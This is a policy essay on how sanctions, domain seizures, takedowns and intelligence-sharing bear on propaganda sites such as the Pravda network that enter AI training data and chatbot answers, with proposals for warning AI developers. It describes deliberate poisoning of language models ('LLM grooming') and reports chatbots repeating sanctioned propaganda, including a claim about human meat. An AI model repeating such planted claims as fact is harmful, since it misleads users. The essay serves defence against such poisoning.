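On 15 July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, its founder Yevgeny Shevchenko, eight other people and five other organisations. One of those organisations was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) says the group is fake and that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, created it in 2021. The foundation took part in a campaign that accused French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger.

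The listing freezes any assets these people and organisations have in the EU. It also forbids anyone to provide them with funds or economic resources, even indirectly, according to *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Council, where the member states' ministers meet, acted under a 2024 regulation on Russia's "destabilising activities", which covers information manipulation. It therefore didn't have to show that TigerWeb had committed a crime.

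The Council justifies the TigerWeb listing in two sentences, stating that the company runs the network and concluding that it is helping to carry out Russian government policies that threaten the EU's stability. The justification does not mention AI. If TigerWeb sued, the EU's judges would ask whether the decision had a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The Court of Justice set out this test in 2013, and it requires much less proof than a criminal court would.

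Appeals sometimes succeed. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled sanctions on Prigozhin's mother because the Council had relied on little more than their family relationship. But a sanctioned company can go to court only after its assets are frozen, and the case can take a year or more.

The process was slow. VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, the EU created this set of sanctions in October, and the listing came nine months later. All the member states have to agree to each name. According to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* notice for April 2026, the regime by then covered 69 people and 19 organisations, 26 more names than in July 2025. By comparison, the Pravda network alone has more than 150 sites.

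An asset freeze hurts most if the target has European bank accounts or customers, and TigerWeb, a web design company in Crimea, may have neither. But it probably needs servers. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the European Commission clarified that hosting content for sanctioned media counts as providing economic resources. A European company that knowingly hosts a Pravda site for TigerWeb is therefore probably breaking the law, but TigerWeb can move the site to a host outside the EU.

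The listing is also not much use as a blocklist. The only web address in TigerWeb's entry is the company's own homepage, Tigerweb.ru, which advertises web design. A developer who excluded only the listed addresses would still have the propaganda in the training data.

### The ban on Russian broadcasters

The EU separately bans the broadcasting of certain Russian outlets. The ban began in March 2022 with the English, French, German and Spanish editions of RT and Sputnik. It later grew to 32 outlets, including RIA Novosti and Izvestia, according to *Defending Democracy* from the British defence think tank RUSI.

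This broadcasting ban restricts what a company publishes, even when someone else distributes it, while an asset freeze restricts dealings with the company. Operators may not broadcast the outlets' content or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it, by any means. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Traugott Ickeroth* (2026), which arose from a German criminal case against three people, quotes this wording.

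RIA Novosti is one of the Pravda network's main sources, and when a Pravda site copies a RIA Novosti article, the text is still the content of a banned outlet. The older ban on RIA Novosti may therefore restrict the network's articles more than the sanctions on TigerWeb do.

RT's French channel challenged the ban and lost in *RT France v Council*, decided in July 2022. The General Court accepted that the Council had the power to impose the ban and enough evidence that the channel supported Russia's war. It considered the ban a proportionate limit on free expression, partly because the ban was temporary, and accepted that the urgency justified not hearing the channel first. The EU had acted within about a week of the invasion, which shows that it can move quickly when ministers want it to.

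Enforcement has been poor. ISD's *Holding the line* tested access to 58 sanctioned sites through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries and found that the providers blocked less than a quarter of the attempts. Science Feedback found that people in the EU could still view Facebook accounts that appeared to belong to shows on sanctioned channels, including some accounts that Facebook had verified as controlled by the Russian government.

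### Do the sanctions apply to AI companies?

The asset freeze probably doesn't cover training, because a developer who copies a free article from a Pravda site pays TigerWeb nothing and gives it nothing of obvious value. The freeze is more likely to cover buying a licence to the articles.

The broadcasting ban could more plausibly apply to training data. Copying an article from RT, a banned outlet, into a private corpus hardly seems like broadcasting, because the corpus has no audience, but publishing a corpus for anyone to download looks more like distribution. If a court agreed, open developers such as the Allen Institute would face more legal risk than companies that keep their data secret. That would be unfortunate, because outsiders can only check the open developers' data. Providing a finished model might also count as distribution. Llama, for example, reproduced RT's story about biological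 laboratories almost word for word without any web search.

A chatbot that searches the web and quotes RT is a much easier case. The Commission treats the technologies named in the ban as examples and says the ban also covers search engines, caching services, social media and hosting companies. In 2022 it told search engines to keep RT and Sputnik out of the results they show in the EU, including short descriptions of the content. It reasoned that people might never find the pages without a search engine. A chatbot's summary goes further than a search result because the user doesn't have to open the page.

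On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The German broadcaster DW reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to fall under that law. OpenAI now has additional duties, such as removing illegal content, and could be fined up to 6 percent of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

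The classification doesn't determine what sanctions law means, but OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that ChatGPT is a search engine under one EU law and not the other. If quoting RT breaks the ban, the quotation is presumably also illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

The best argument against applying the ban strictly is that some quotations are useful. The Global Disinformation Index thinks a chatbot may cite a sanctioned site as long as it names the source clearly, gives context and debunks the claim where appropriate. A user who has heard an RT story needs to know what RT said to understand a correction. But the instruction to search engines would rule out even a short description of the article, so a chatbot that followed it might have to refuse questions about the story.

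No EU court or regulator seems to have decided whether the ban covers training or chatbot answers. *RT France v Council* was about a television channel, and the Commission wrote to the search engines before ChatGPT existed. A company's lawyers could therefore defend either practice, though training seems much easier to defend than quoting in chatbot answers.

Most chatbots supply content from sanctioned outlets despite the ban. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom group, tested six in June and August 2026 by asking for news from these outlets. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised the articles and supplied links and excerpts. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied only after repeated requests. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots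 supplied the content after finding web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

Meta AI refused, so compliance is technically possible. RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its duties on disinformation, and to open proceedings against the other companies. OpenAI said it would look more closely at the findings.

RSF's test shows a legal problem more than a problem of deception, because a person who asks for the latest from RT knows where the answer comes from. A chatbot that uses a sanctioned source the user has never heard of is more worrying.

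### A sanctioned source, one year later

Demos, a British think tank, studied this using the Foundation to Battle Injustice as a case study. It published the results in July 2026, a year after the EU sanctioned the foundation. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine feared that hostile states could use the techniques of "generative engine optimisation", the business of getting a client's pages into chatbots' answers.

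The team took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that they put these prompts to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Miller (2026) gives the total in *AI Manipulation* as 3,000 answers, or four for each combination of claim, language and model if the team divided them evenly.

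The models endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or presented them as a legitimate side of a debate in 16.6 percent of the answers. In another 30.9 percent, they discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. They rejected or debunked the claims in 52 percent.

One of the claims was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited a foundation article as evidence that processed human meat was going to military warehouses and shops. Mistral Small 3.2 supported another story, which linked Ukraine's power shortages to cryptocurrency mining by Zelenskyy.

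The sanctions hadn't stopped chatbots from using the foundation's articles. But the study can't show whether the sanctions had any effect, because it has no matching test from before July 2025, and the share might once have been higher. At least three of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, came out before the listing, so the sanctions couldn't have changed what they learned in training, only what they found on the web afterwards.

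The models were weaker than those most people used by mid-2026. OpenAI told Euronews that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini, which had only been available to developers, and Mistral again distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These are fair points about the size of the number, but they don't explain why a source that both the EU and the US had sanctioned still appeared at all.

flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the study, makes two good criticisms. Demos treats the technical settings of the foundation's pages as a sign that the operators were targeting AI. Miller writes that 98 percent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The blog replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting by itself, and that Demos's own website has it too. It is therefore poor evidence of intent.

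Another criticism in the blog is that Demos didn't check whether the models had retrieved the claims or learned them in training. Miller describes the problem as one of retrieval, and the answers cited 437 different links to the foundation's material. These links make retrieval likely in many cases, but they don't prove that the claims came from the linked pages. Running the same prompts with web search switched off would have helped to show which claims the models had learned in training.

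Those 437 links led to a group of sites that repeat each other, so that one source looks like many. The EU's entry for the foundation lists a single web address. A company that blocked only that address would comply with the most obvious reading of the list but still let the claims in through the other sites.

### Seizing domains

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized 32 domains from Doppelgänger, the Russian campaign known for imitating Western news sites. Some of the domains copied the names of the Washington Post and Fox News.

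The US has no general ban on foreign propaganda, and the First Amendment would make one very hard to defend. Prosecutors instead used laws against money laundering and trademark counterfeiting. They argued that the Russian companies behind the campaign, already under US sanctions, had illegally paid for American domain services, and that the imitation newspapers misused real trademarks.

A judge can approve a seizure like this without hearing from the owner if an FBI agent's sworn statement shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the domains were involved in a crime. An owner who wants a domain back can contest the forfeiture, but in practice the owner of a site imitating the Washington Post would have to appear in an American court and explain who was paying for it. If the owner does contest it, the government generally has to show that its case is more likely true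 than not.

Authorities can take a domain offline within hours of a judge signing the warrant, but in the case of Doppelgänger, the warrant came two years after researchers had exposed the operation.

The same approach might not work against the Pravda network. TigerWeb doesn't pretend to be the Washington Post, so the trademark argument would probably fail. Prosecutors would need to find another crime, such as payments to American companies in violation of US sanctions.

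A seizure also takes only the domain name, so the operators keep their articles and can put them up at a new address the same day. It places no duty on anyone who has copied the text. Since 1988, US sanctions law has contained an exemption for "informational materials", which Congress added to stop presidents from blocking foreign books and films. An American developer can probably train on a sanctioned outlet's free articles without breaking US sanctions, even if a European court eventually decided that the EU's rules were stricter.

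### OpenAI and the International Burke Institute

Companies can close accounts without a court order. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT users who were promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute says its website belongs to an "expert community" in Israel. It publishes an index of national sovereignty that flatters Russia, and it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

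OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" came from Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. An article about Germany on the website mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, and one on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

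This evidence is quite persuasive, and much of it comes from private prompts that no archive or outside researcher could have seen. But OpenAI set the standard of proof, judged the evidence and carried out the penalty, and it mentions no appeal in its report. The lack of an appeal may not matter much for people who were disguising their nationality. But OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, and it couldn't establish how they were connected to the Russian users. Those people might want to object if other companies started blocking the website.

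OpenAI doesn't say when the users opened their accounts, so it is hard to judge how quickly it acted. The website dates from February 2025, about 18 months before the report. Most of the posts had few views, though the related Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The larger problem for training data is that OpenAI's bans left all of the website's articles online, where a crawler would copy them. The users had ChatGPT write short posts advertising the website, but not the articles themselves. The stolen academic prose should score well on a quality filter. A filter for duplicates might catch it, but would not catch the institute's own reports attacking France, Germany and the EU.

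OpenAI could deal with this more easily than almost anyone, because it trains models and runs a search tool and could exclude the website from both without asking permission. OpenAI doesn't mention doing either in its report. The investigators were looking for people who misuse ChatGPT to produce propaganda, and the separate job of protecting ChatGPT from propaganda probably belongs to a different team.

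Other companies have been less willing to act. For Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*, researchers reported posts with sanctioned Russian content to X. X removed only one and replied that the rest broke no EU law. In seven cases, it replied within two minutes. Some Doppelgänger posts later disappeared, although X had said it would take no action.

### What a takedown leaves behind

When a social media company removes an account, it usually removes the account's posts and followers too, so the operator has to start again without an audience. Screenshots of the posts may survive, but hardly anyone sees them.

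Taking down a site can reduce its audience, but propaganda doesn't need an audience to get into training data. The Pravda sites had very few readers, and a crawler needs to visit a page only once. If the page is later removed, chatbots will usually stop finding it in live searches, at least at that address. But Common Crawl and the developers who downloaded its archive still have copies, and a model already trained on the page doesn't change. DFRLab tested whether Llama had memorized Doppelgänger pages that were archived in 2023, at least eight months before the FBI's domain seizures.

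An early takedown could still help a lot by preventing new copies. If someone had taken the English-language Pravda site offline in December 2024, when VIGINUM published its updated list, nearly all of its 40,000 pages would have stayed out of Common Crawl's archive, unless TigerWeb had moved them to a new address. The EU's sanctions came seven months after the list and didn't take the site offline.

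Takedowns can also make old copies of articles harder to judge. A developer who finds a strange article in a three-year-old corpus would normally check the website it came from. If the site has been taken down, the developer sees only a seizure notice or an error message, and the text may look like ordinary news.

It would help if everyone who takes down a site also published its address and the dates when the operation controlled it. The Justice Department came close with Doppelgänger, because its court papers named the 32 domains. A developer could have searched an existing corpus for them and left the matching pages out of the next model's training data.

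## Sharing intelligence about hostile sources with AI developers

On 14 April 2026 a committee of British MPs asked which minister was responsible for dealing with a network of Iranian bots, and never got a clear answer. The bots were on social media, where Britain has a law against foreign interference, but there is no equivalent for training data. An agency that knows about a hostile website also seems to have no regular way of telling the developers who might copy it. Creating one would be fairly easy, because a useful warning can be just a web address and two dates. It is harder to decide who checks the warnings, and what to do about operations that the agencies aren't looking for.

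### Who was responsible for the bots?

More than 1,300 X accounts claiming to belong to young supporters of Scottish independence went quiet when Iran's internet went down in June 2025. When they came back, they praised Iran's supreme leader for a while and then returned to Scottish politics. The accounts had drawn more than 224 million views.

Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, used the accounts as a test case. According to the transcript of the committee's hearing, *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), she asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, who had dealt with them. Narayan said that the Home Office was responsible for the law that makes foreign interference a criminal offence. His own department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), oversaw the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with that offence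 online, and the regulator Ofcom enforced the act. Talitha Rowland, a DSIT official, added that Ofcom was independent and answered to Parliament.

Thornberry had already asked two other ministers, who both said it was DSIT's job. She had also written to Ofcom, whose chief executive replied that the law set a high bar, both for platforms to act and for Ofcom to hold them to account. Narayan thought the bar was low, since a platform needs only "reasonable grounds to infer" foreign interference.

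They may both be right. The standard of proof is low, but the offence has three conditions. The committee worried most about having to show that a foreign government was behind a post, which operators take care to hide.

Thornberry then asked for one example of a platform removing foreign interference because of the law. Narayan couldn't give one and offered to write to the platforms. Rowland said platforms did remove such material and published some of what they found, but that Ofcom had to judge whether they were doing enough.

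If the same operators had built 1,300 websites instead, and a developer had trained a model on them, the Home Office's offence would still have applied, but Ofcom would probably have had no platform to hold to account. No one involved would have had a clear duty to tell the developer about the websites.

### A team that keeps its figures secret

DSIT does have a unit, the National Security Online Information Team, that looks for online threats to public safety or national security and flags posts to platforms. Sir John Whittingdale, who had dealt with its predecessor as a minister, asked how many posts it had flagged in the past year and what proportion the platforms had removed. Narayan refused to say, because he didn't want hostile actors to learn about the team's capacity. Thornberry replied that this made it "a little difficult" to hold him to account.

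Rowland said that during the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings, the team tracked false stories as they spread and told platforms about some that hadn't reached them yet. It also pointed out posts that broke a platform's own rules. Her officials talk to platforms every week in the run-up to elections.

A developer could use that kind of early warning before pretraining. But the British arrangement relies on the platforms' published rules. The team can tell X that a post breaks X's rules, and X can check. Few AI companies have published rules on which websites they exclude from training, so an official who asked one to drop a site could cite little besides the government's opinion. Such a request would come close to jawboning, informal government pressure on a firm to suppress or promote speech.

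### Seven departments and a new centre

The Foreign Affairs Committee had already decided that the system wasn't working. Its report of 27 March, *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), counts seven departments with some responsibility for countering foreign information manipulation and finds that none is in overall charge. RUSI's *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency* makes the same criticism. A Defending Democracy Taskforce brings the departments together, but Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reports that the government refused on security grounds to release a full list of attendees. At the hearing, one MP quoted Philip Rycroft, who had reviewed foreign financial interference in British politics, as saying that he hadn't found a single official who could confidently explain how the parts of the system fitted together.

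Nina Jankowicz, who runs the American Sunlight Project, and Nishant Lalwani, who runs a fund for independent journalism, told the committee that hostile actors were poisoning language models with disinformation, especially in languages other than English. The committee recorded this in a short paragraph on media freedom. Its recommendation on AI was a "sandbox" in which officials, intelligence agencies and foreign partners could experiment with AI tools against disinformation. The tools might well find more propaganda, but somebody would still have to pass the findings on to the people who train models.

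The committee's main proposal was a National Counter Disinformation Centre, established in law and overseen by Parliament. It pointed to the National Cyber Security Centre, set up in 2016 within the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which brings together government, intelligence staff and private companies. The cyber centre is probably the best British precedent for what an AI developer needs. Companies are used to getting its warnings about hackers, and they don't usually ask to see the intercepts behind them.

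Narayan was not keen on a new centre. He told the committee that reorganising government departments is "rarely the answer to a problem" and that he cared more about good laws and firm enforcement. The Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's formal response on 8 June. Whittingdale later said that the government had only partially agreed to the centre and wanted to consider it alongside Rycroft's findings (Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

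Narayan had set out the government's view on language models some months earlier, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025). He accepted that the models can spread disinformation and cited the Online Safety Act as protection. The Act covers AI-generated material that is illegal or harmful to children, which does not include a false but lawful claim about the war in Ukraine.

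In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a centre after all, telling the UN General Assembly that a National Centre for Information Defence would "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. According to Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, the Cabinet Office is leading the early work. Intelligence agencies, police and social media companies are helping to decide how the centre could operate. AI developers aren't on that list. Two months later, Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) found that the centre's remit was still undefined, so there is time to add AI developers.

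Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital but argues that Britain must also make better use of resources it already has. The AI Security Institute looks like a good candidate, since Narayan told MPs that it can test companies' models before release. It could run something like the Estonian propaganda test on an unreleased model and tell the developer which answers were slanted, although pretraining would be over by then.

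### Warnings that anyone can check

France set up VIGINUM in 2021, within the office that coordinates national security for the prime minister. It works from public sources, and an ethics committee reviews its activities. Under French rules, it looks for a foreign actor, a threat to the nation's fundamental interests, claims that are plainly false or misleading, and deliberate mass distribution by artificial means.

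VIGINUM published the addresses of the Pravda network's sites along with its reasoning, so developers in any country could read all of it, reject what they disagreed with and use the rest, without a security clearance or a contact in the French government.

The method would miss much official Chinese phrasing, and also the Hanover Institute's carefully accurate reports, because it requires claims to be false or misleading. VIGINUM also can't take anything down. Alliance4Europe reports that it flagged four foreign incidents during France's local elections in 2026, and that its partners then blocked nearly 200 accounts. AI developers have no obvious place in that arrangement. They can read VIGINUM's reports like anyone else, but someone at the company has to follow them.

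In April 2026 an EU official asked AI companies to cooperate in detecting LLM grooming. The request was sensible, since only the companies can search their private training data, but a company that ignored it would not obviously have broken any law.

### What the United States closed

In 2025 the US government shut most of its units that tracked foreign influence. In February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed warnings to social media companies. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of censoring Americans. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, whose job was to combine intelligence from the various agencies.

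The US government presumably still collects much of the same intelligence, but it has lost the staff whose job included sharing it with people outside government. In May 2025, the FBI co-signed the NSA's guide urging companies to filter disinformation out of their training data. Three months earlier, it had lost the task force whose staff were best placed to tell those companies what to filter.

A British centre will face the same accusation of censorship. Alliance4Europe notes that people online already call it a "Ministry of Truth". In 2022 Jankowicz was chosen to lead a disinformation board at the US Department of Homeland Security, which the department suspended within weeks amid similar accusations. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (2026), she writes that the department "miserably failed" at a challenge very like the one Burnham has taken on.

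### Groups that could pass warnings on

A government doesn't have to contact every developer itself if companies can warn each other. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for this purpose, like those in other sectors. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director. The plan gave no deadline, and the AI-ISAC doesn't seem to have opened. It was also meant to share information about AI security threats with critical infrastructure sectors, including organisations such as hospitals, which would want to know about a flaw in a model they use but can do very little about a propaganda site in its training data.

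The Frontier Model Forum's membership makes it well suited to sharing intelligence about hostile sources. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in 2025 its member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum has concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a list of propaganda domains could arguably count as threat information under the agreement. Lawyers would want to review the antitrust risk first. Small developers outside the forum, such as Tilde, would miss out, even though a team of 12 needs the list more than Google does.

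The FIMI-ISAC, founded in 2023, is a European group of mostly nonprofit organisations that investigate foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its members collect the kind of evidence AI developers need, but they mostly share it with each other and with governments.

The simplest fix might be for the FIMI-ISAC to send the Frontier Model Forum a list of hostile sources and publish the same list for everyone else. No government would have to create anything, but one might have to help pay for the list, since nonprofits can't maintain it indefinitely on project grants.

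### What a warning would contain

Security teams use the term "indicator" for evidence that helps them recognise an attack. For a hacked computer, an indicator might be the address of the attacker's server. For a training corpus, the most useful indicators are probably domains, repeated passages of text and date ranges.

A domain name is the easiest type of intelligence for a developer to use, if the developer has kept the address and date of every page, as ETSI recommends. Including a date range lets the developer keep pages from before a propagandist bought the site.

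Matching repeated text finds copies on other people's sites, which domain lists miss. The agency could send developers the passages or their fingerprints, which are hashes of overlapping runs of words. A small edit changes only some of the hashes, so the rest still match. This method can't match a translation to the original, so an article that the Pravda network publishes in 40 languages needs 40 sets of fingerprints.

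A good warning would also state who issued it, how confident they are, and what the evidence is or why they can't show it. Warnings could use STIX, a format security firms already use, which has fields for dates and confidence and lets the sender withdraw a warning. The EU's diplomatic service has used it to describe influence operations.

Warnings about hostile sources stay useful longer for training data than for computer security. Hackers abandon a server after a few weeks, which makes its address nearly useless to network defenders, but a crawled page stays in the archive. VIGINUM's list from February 2024 can still be used to clean a corpus assembled in 2027. Slow declassification is therefore less damaging than it first appears, although a late warning doesn't help models trained before its release.

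The agency's analysts would check a warning first, but someone outside the agency should check it too. Members of the FIMI-ISAC could visit the sites and see whether they match the warning's description. They would have to do this independently because list-makers copy from one another, so one person's mistake may put a domain on five lists.

In the last step, the developer's staff would search the corpus, count the matches and read a sample. They could then delete the pages, give them less weight in training, label them with their source or keep them. Ideally they would also report the count back, because agencies currently have to guess from public archives whether an operation is reaching commercial models. Agencies would learn more from even a rough figure from one large company than from another year of testing chatbots.

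### A worked example

The Pravda network runs sites aimed at the UK, Scotland and Wales. Alliance4Europe has counted more than 177,000 articles on them since late 2024, with about 200 a day appearing this year. Suppose the new British centre is running in 2027 and warns a developer preparing to train a model.

The first part of the warning lists the three domains, with a start date in late 2024 and no end date. It states the centre's high confidence and cites public evidence, including the EU's sanctions on the company that runs the network. The developer searches its records and finds, say, 6,000 matching pages. Two employees read 200 of them. Almost all are copies of Russian state media or Telegram posts, so the developer removes all 6,000, and the work takes about a day.

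The centre has to be careful with the second part, which is meant to catch the same articles on other websites. According to Alliance4Europe, the fourth-largest source for the network's UK site is a Telegram channel branded with the name of Tommy Robinson, a British far-right activist. If the centre made fingerprints from everything on the site, they would also match British blogs and newspapers that quote the channel. A British government body would then be helping the developer remove a British activist's lawful opinions from an AI model because a Russian network had copied them.

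The centre can avoid most of this by fingerprinting only text that first appeared in Russian state outlets. Comparing publication times should usually show where an article first appeared. The times would need to be accurate, because when the network covered protests in France in October 2026, nine in ten of its copies appeared within five minutes of the original.

Text matching also produces many false alarms in a corpus as large as Olmo 3's final mix, even if the software flags only one innocent page in 100,000.

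3,150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 31,500

If the corpus also contains 10,000 real copies and the software finds every one, it flags 41,500 pages. About three-quarters of those are innocent, even if the software wrongly flags only one innocent page in 100,000. The developer could reasonably delete pages from the three domains automatically, but the text matches need a second check or a gentler response, such as cutting out only the copied passage.

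### When a warning is wrong

Suppose one of those false alarms involved a Welsh news site. The network copied the site's report about a hospital closure, the centre mistook the copy for Russian text, and three developers removed the original.

An editor whose website vanishes from Google can see the loss of visitors, but has no way of noticing when the site vanishes from a training corpus. A fair system would therefore need a public page where anyone can look up a domain and see who reported it and why. Where the reason is secret, the page could at least show that it is secret and how to complain.

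If the complaint succeeds, the centre withdraws the warning, and the withdrawal has to reach everyone who received the original. Informal arrangements tend to fail at this step, because when an official emails a contact at OpenAI, nobody has a list of who else to tell. With a shared file, each developer's software can pick up the change overnight.

The chatbot's search tool can then use the site again at once, but the model can't learn from it until the next training run. Wrongly excluding one English news site probably does very little harm, but a Welsh one could be a noticeable share of a model's training text in that language. Warnings that affect small languages therefore deserve a stricter check before anyone acts on them.

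### Evidence that only agencies have

Independent researchers uncovered much of what is known about these operations, but developers still need intelligence agencies, mainly for attribution. When the FBI asked a judge for permission to seize the Doppelgänger domains, its sworn statement drew on the Russian companies' internal documents, including notes of meetings with officials. Nobody could have learned what those documents showed from the websites alone. Similarly, an agency with an intercepted invoice could name the client that VIGINUM suspected TigerWeb had but couldn't identify.

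A developer can see for itself that 50 sites carry the same article, but it usually can't tell whether their owner is a ministry or someone trying to make money from adverts. Alliance4Europe found that commercial suppliers sell the same fake accounts and AI-written content to any client, so state and commercial operations can look identical from the outside.

A developer can't check evidence it isn't allowed to see, so one option is to treat a secret warning as a tip. The agency names some domains worth checking, and the developer or an outside researcher decides from public evidence whether they belong to an operation. Some true warnings would fail that test, and the developer would keep the pages. That seems acceptable, since a few thousand pages may have little effect on a model, while a habit of obeying unexplained government lists could have a large effect.

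The committee thinks British agencies classify too much. It wants the government to declassify examples that "would resonate with the public", such as the bots in kilts. Developers need more routine data, such as a spreadsheet of 400 domains with dates. That may be easier to release, because a list of public websites needn't reveal how anyone found out who owned them. But if the sites have nothing visible in common, the operators would know from the list that someone had infiltrated their operation.

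### What agencies don't look for

The Foreign Office told the committee that it had focused on Russian operations in Europe because it lacked the money to do more. A list based on that work would be full of Pravda domains, many of which VIGINUM and others have already published. It would probably cover little of the official Chinese wording that Waight and colleagues traced, which no agency seems to have looked for in training data.

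Agencies are also unlikely to report a friendly government. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the British government's distinction between open influence, such as diplomacy, and covert interference, which could apply to any country. The reports the Hanover Institute produced for Israel before disclosing its funding look closer to covert interference. But Burnham described the centre's targets as hostile states, and GCHQ seems very unlikely to warn OpenAI about an ally's public relations firm. As with the Global Disinformation Index's proposed exclusion list, developers would have to learn about allies' activities from journalists and the US register of foreign agents.

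DSIT told the committee that it looks at disinformation affecting people in Britain regardless of who is behind it, so its work can cover domestic speech. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, one of the committee's models, can look only at the behaviour of foreign actors. The Swedish rule leaves gaps, and Alliance4Europe mentions one AI-run network for hire that Sweden's central bank spotted first. It still seems the better rule for training data. An author who has a single post removed from X can see that it has gone and complain, but a writer whose work is removed from a corpus gets no sign of it. A government that could arrange such removals for its own citizens would be very hard to catch.

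Some of the secrecy that frustrated MPs in April is unnecessary here. A government could publish how many domains it had sent to developers, how many it had later withdrawn and how many complaints it had upheld. A propagandist would learn almost nothing from those totals. Developers could also publish their own figures without a minister's permission.

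## When governments decide which data is legitimate

China has the clearest rules on who must check training data. The company that offers a chatbot to the public must check it, and the state decides what to look for. In the United States, people have mostly argued about whether officials may even suggest such checks. Experience in both countries gives good reasons not to let a government choose the data, but much weaker reasons to stop it from telling developers what it knows.

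### China's training-data rules

Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but exempt research groups and companies whose systems the public can't use. A provider must use data from lawful sources and work to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The measures also treat the provider as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes, so the provider can't shift responsibility to the website that supplied the text.

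Officials can make a provider explain where its training data came from, but must keep the answer confidential. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service.

The Interim Measures don't explain how to check billions of pages. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, does. It is formally a recommendation but is meant to support the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

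Before collecting from a source, a company must examine a random sample of its content. A source can be a web domain, a supplier or a ready-made dataset. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit, which should catch a site that has changed in the meantime.

The company must then filter the remaining data, using keywords, classifiers or human readers. The standard suggests two tests of the result. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and must find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must pass.

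Some of these rules would be useful anywhere. Companies must keep records of the pages they collect, and assessors check a sample of 1,000 items for the source and time of collection. A companion standard requires source details on every item, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. ETSI only recommends records like these. The Chinese standard also forbids companies to copy pages whose owners object through robots.txt. Most Western crawlers obey robots.txt voluntarily.

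Nobody outside China knows how strictly companies follow these requirements. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

### What counts as illegal

The 5 percent limit covers 29 types of content. Many would be familiar to a European lawyer, such as defamation, breach of privacy, copyright infringement and racial discrimination. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values". These include terrorism and pornography, but also content that harms the national image or undermines social stability, and anything else Chinese law prohibits. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of a draft of the companion standard, explains that "safety" in the draft includes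 censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Suppose a Chinese developer samples 1,000 articles from a newspaper in Taiwan and decides that 60 of them, or 6 percent, harm China's image. The developer then has to leave out the whole newspaper, including the other 940 articles about baseball, typhoons and house prices. A party newspaper that never criticises the government would pass. The standard also requires companies to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, without giving a ratio, and it counts text from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao as foreign.

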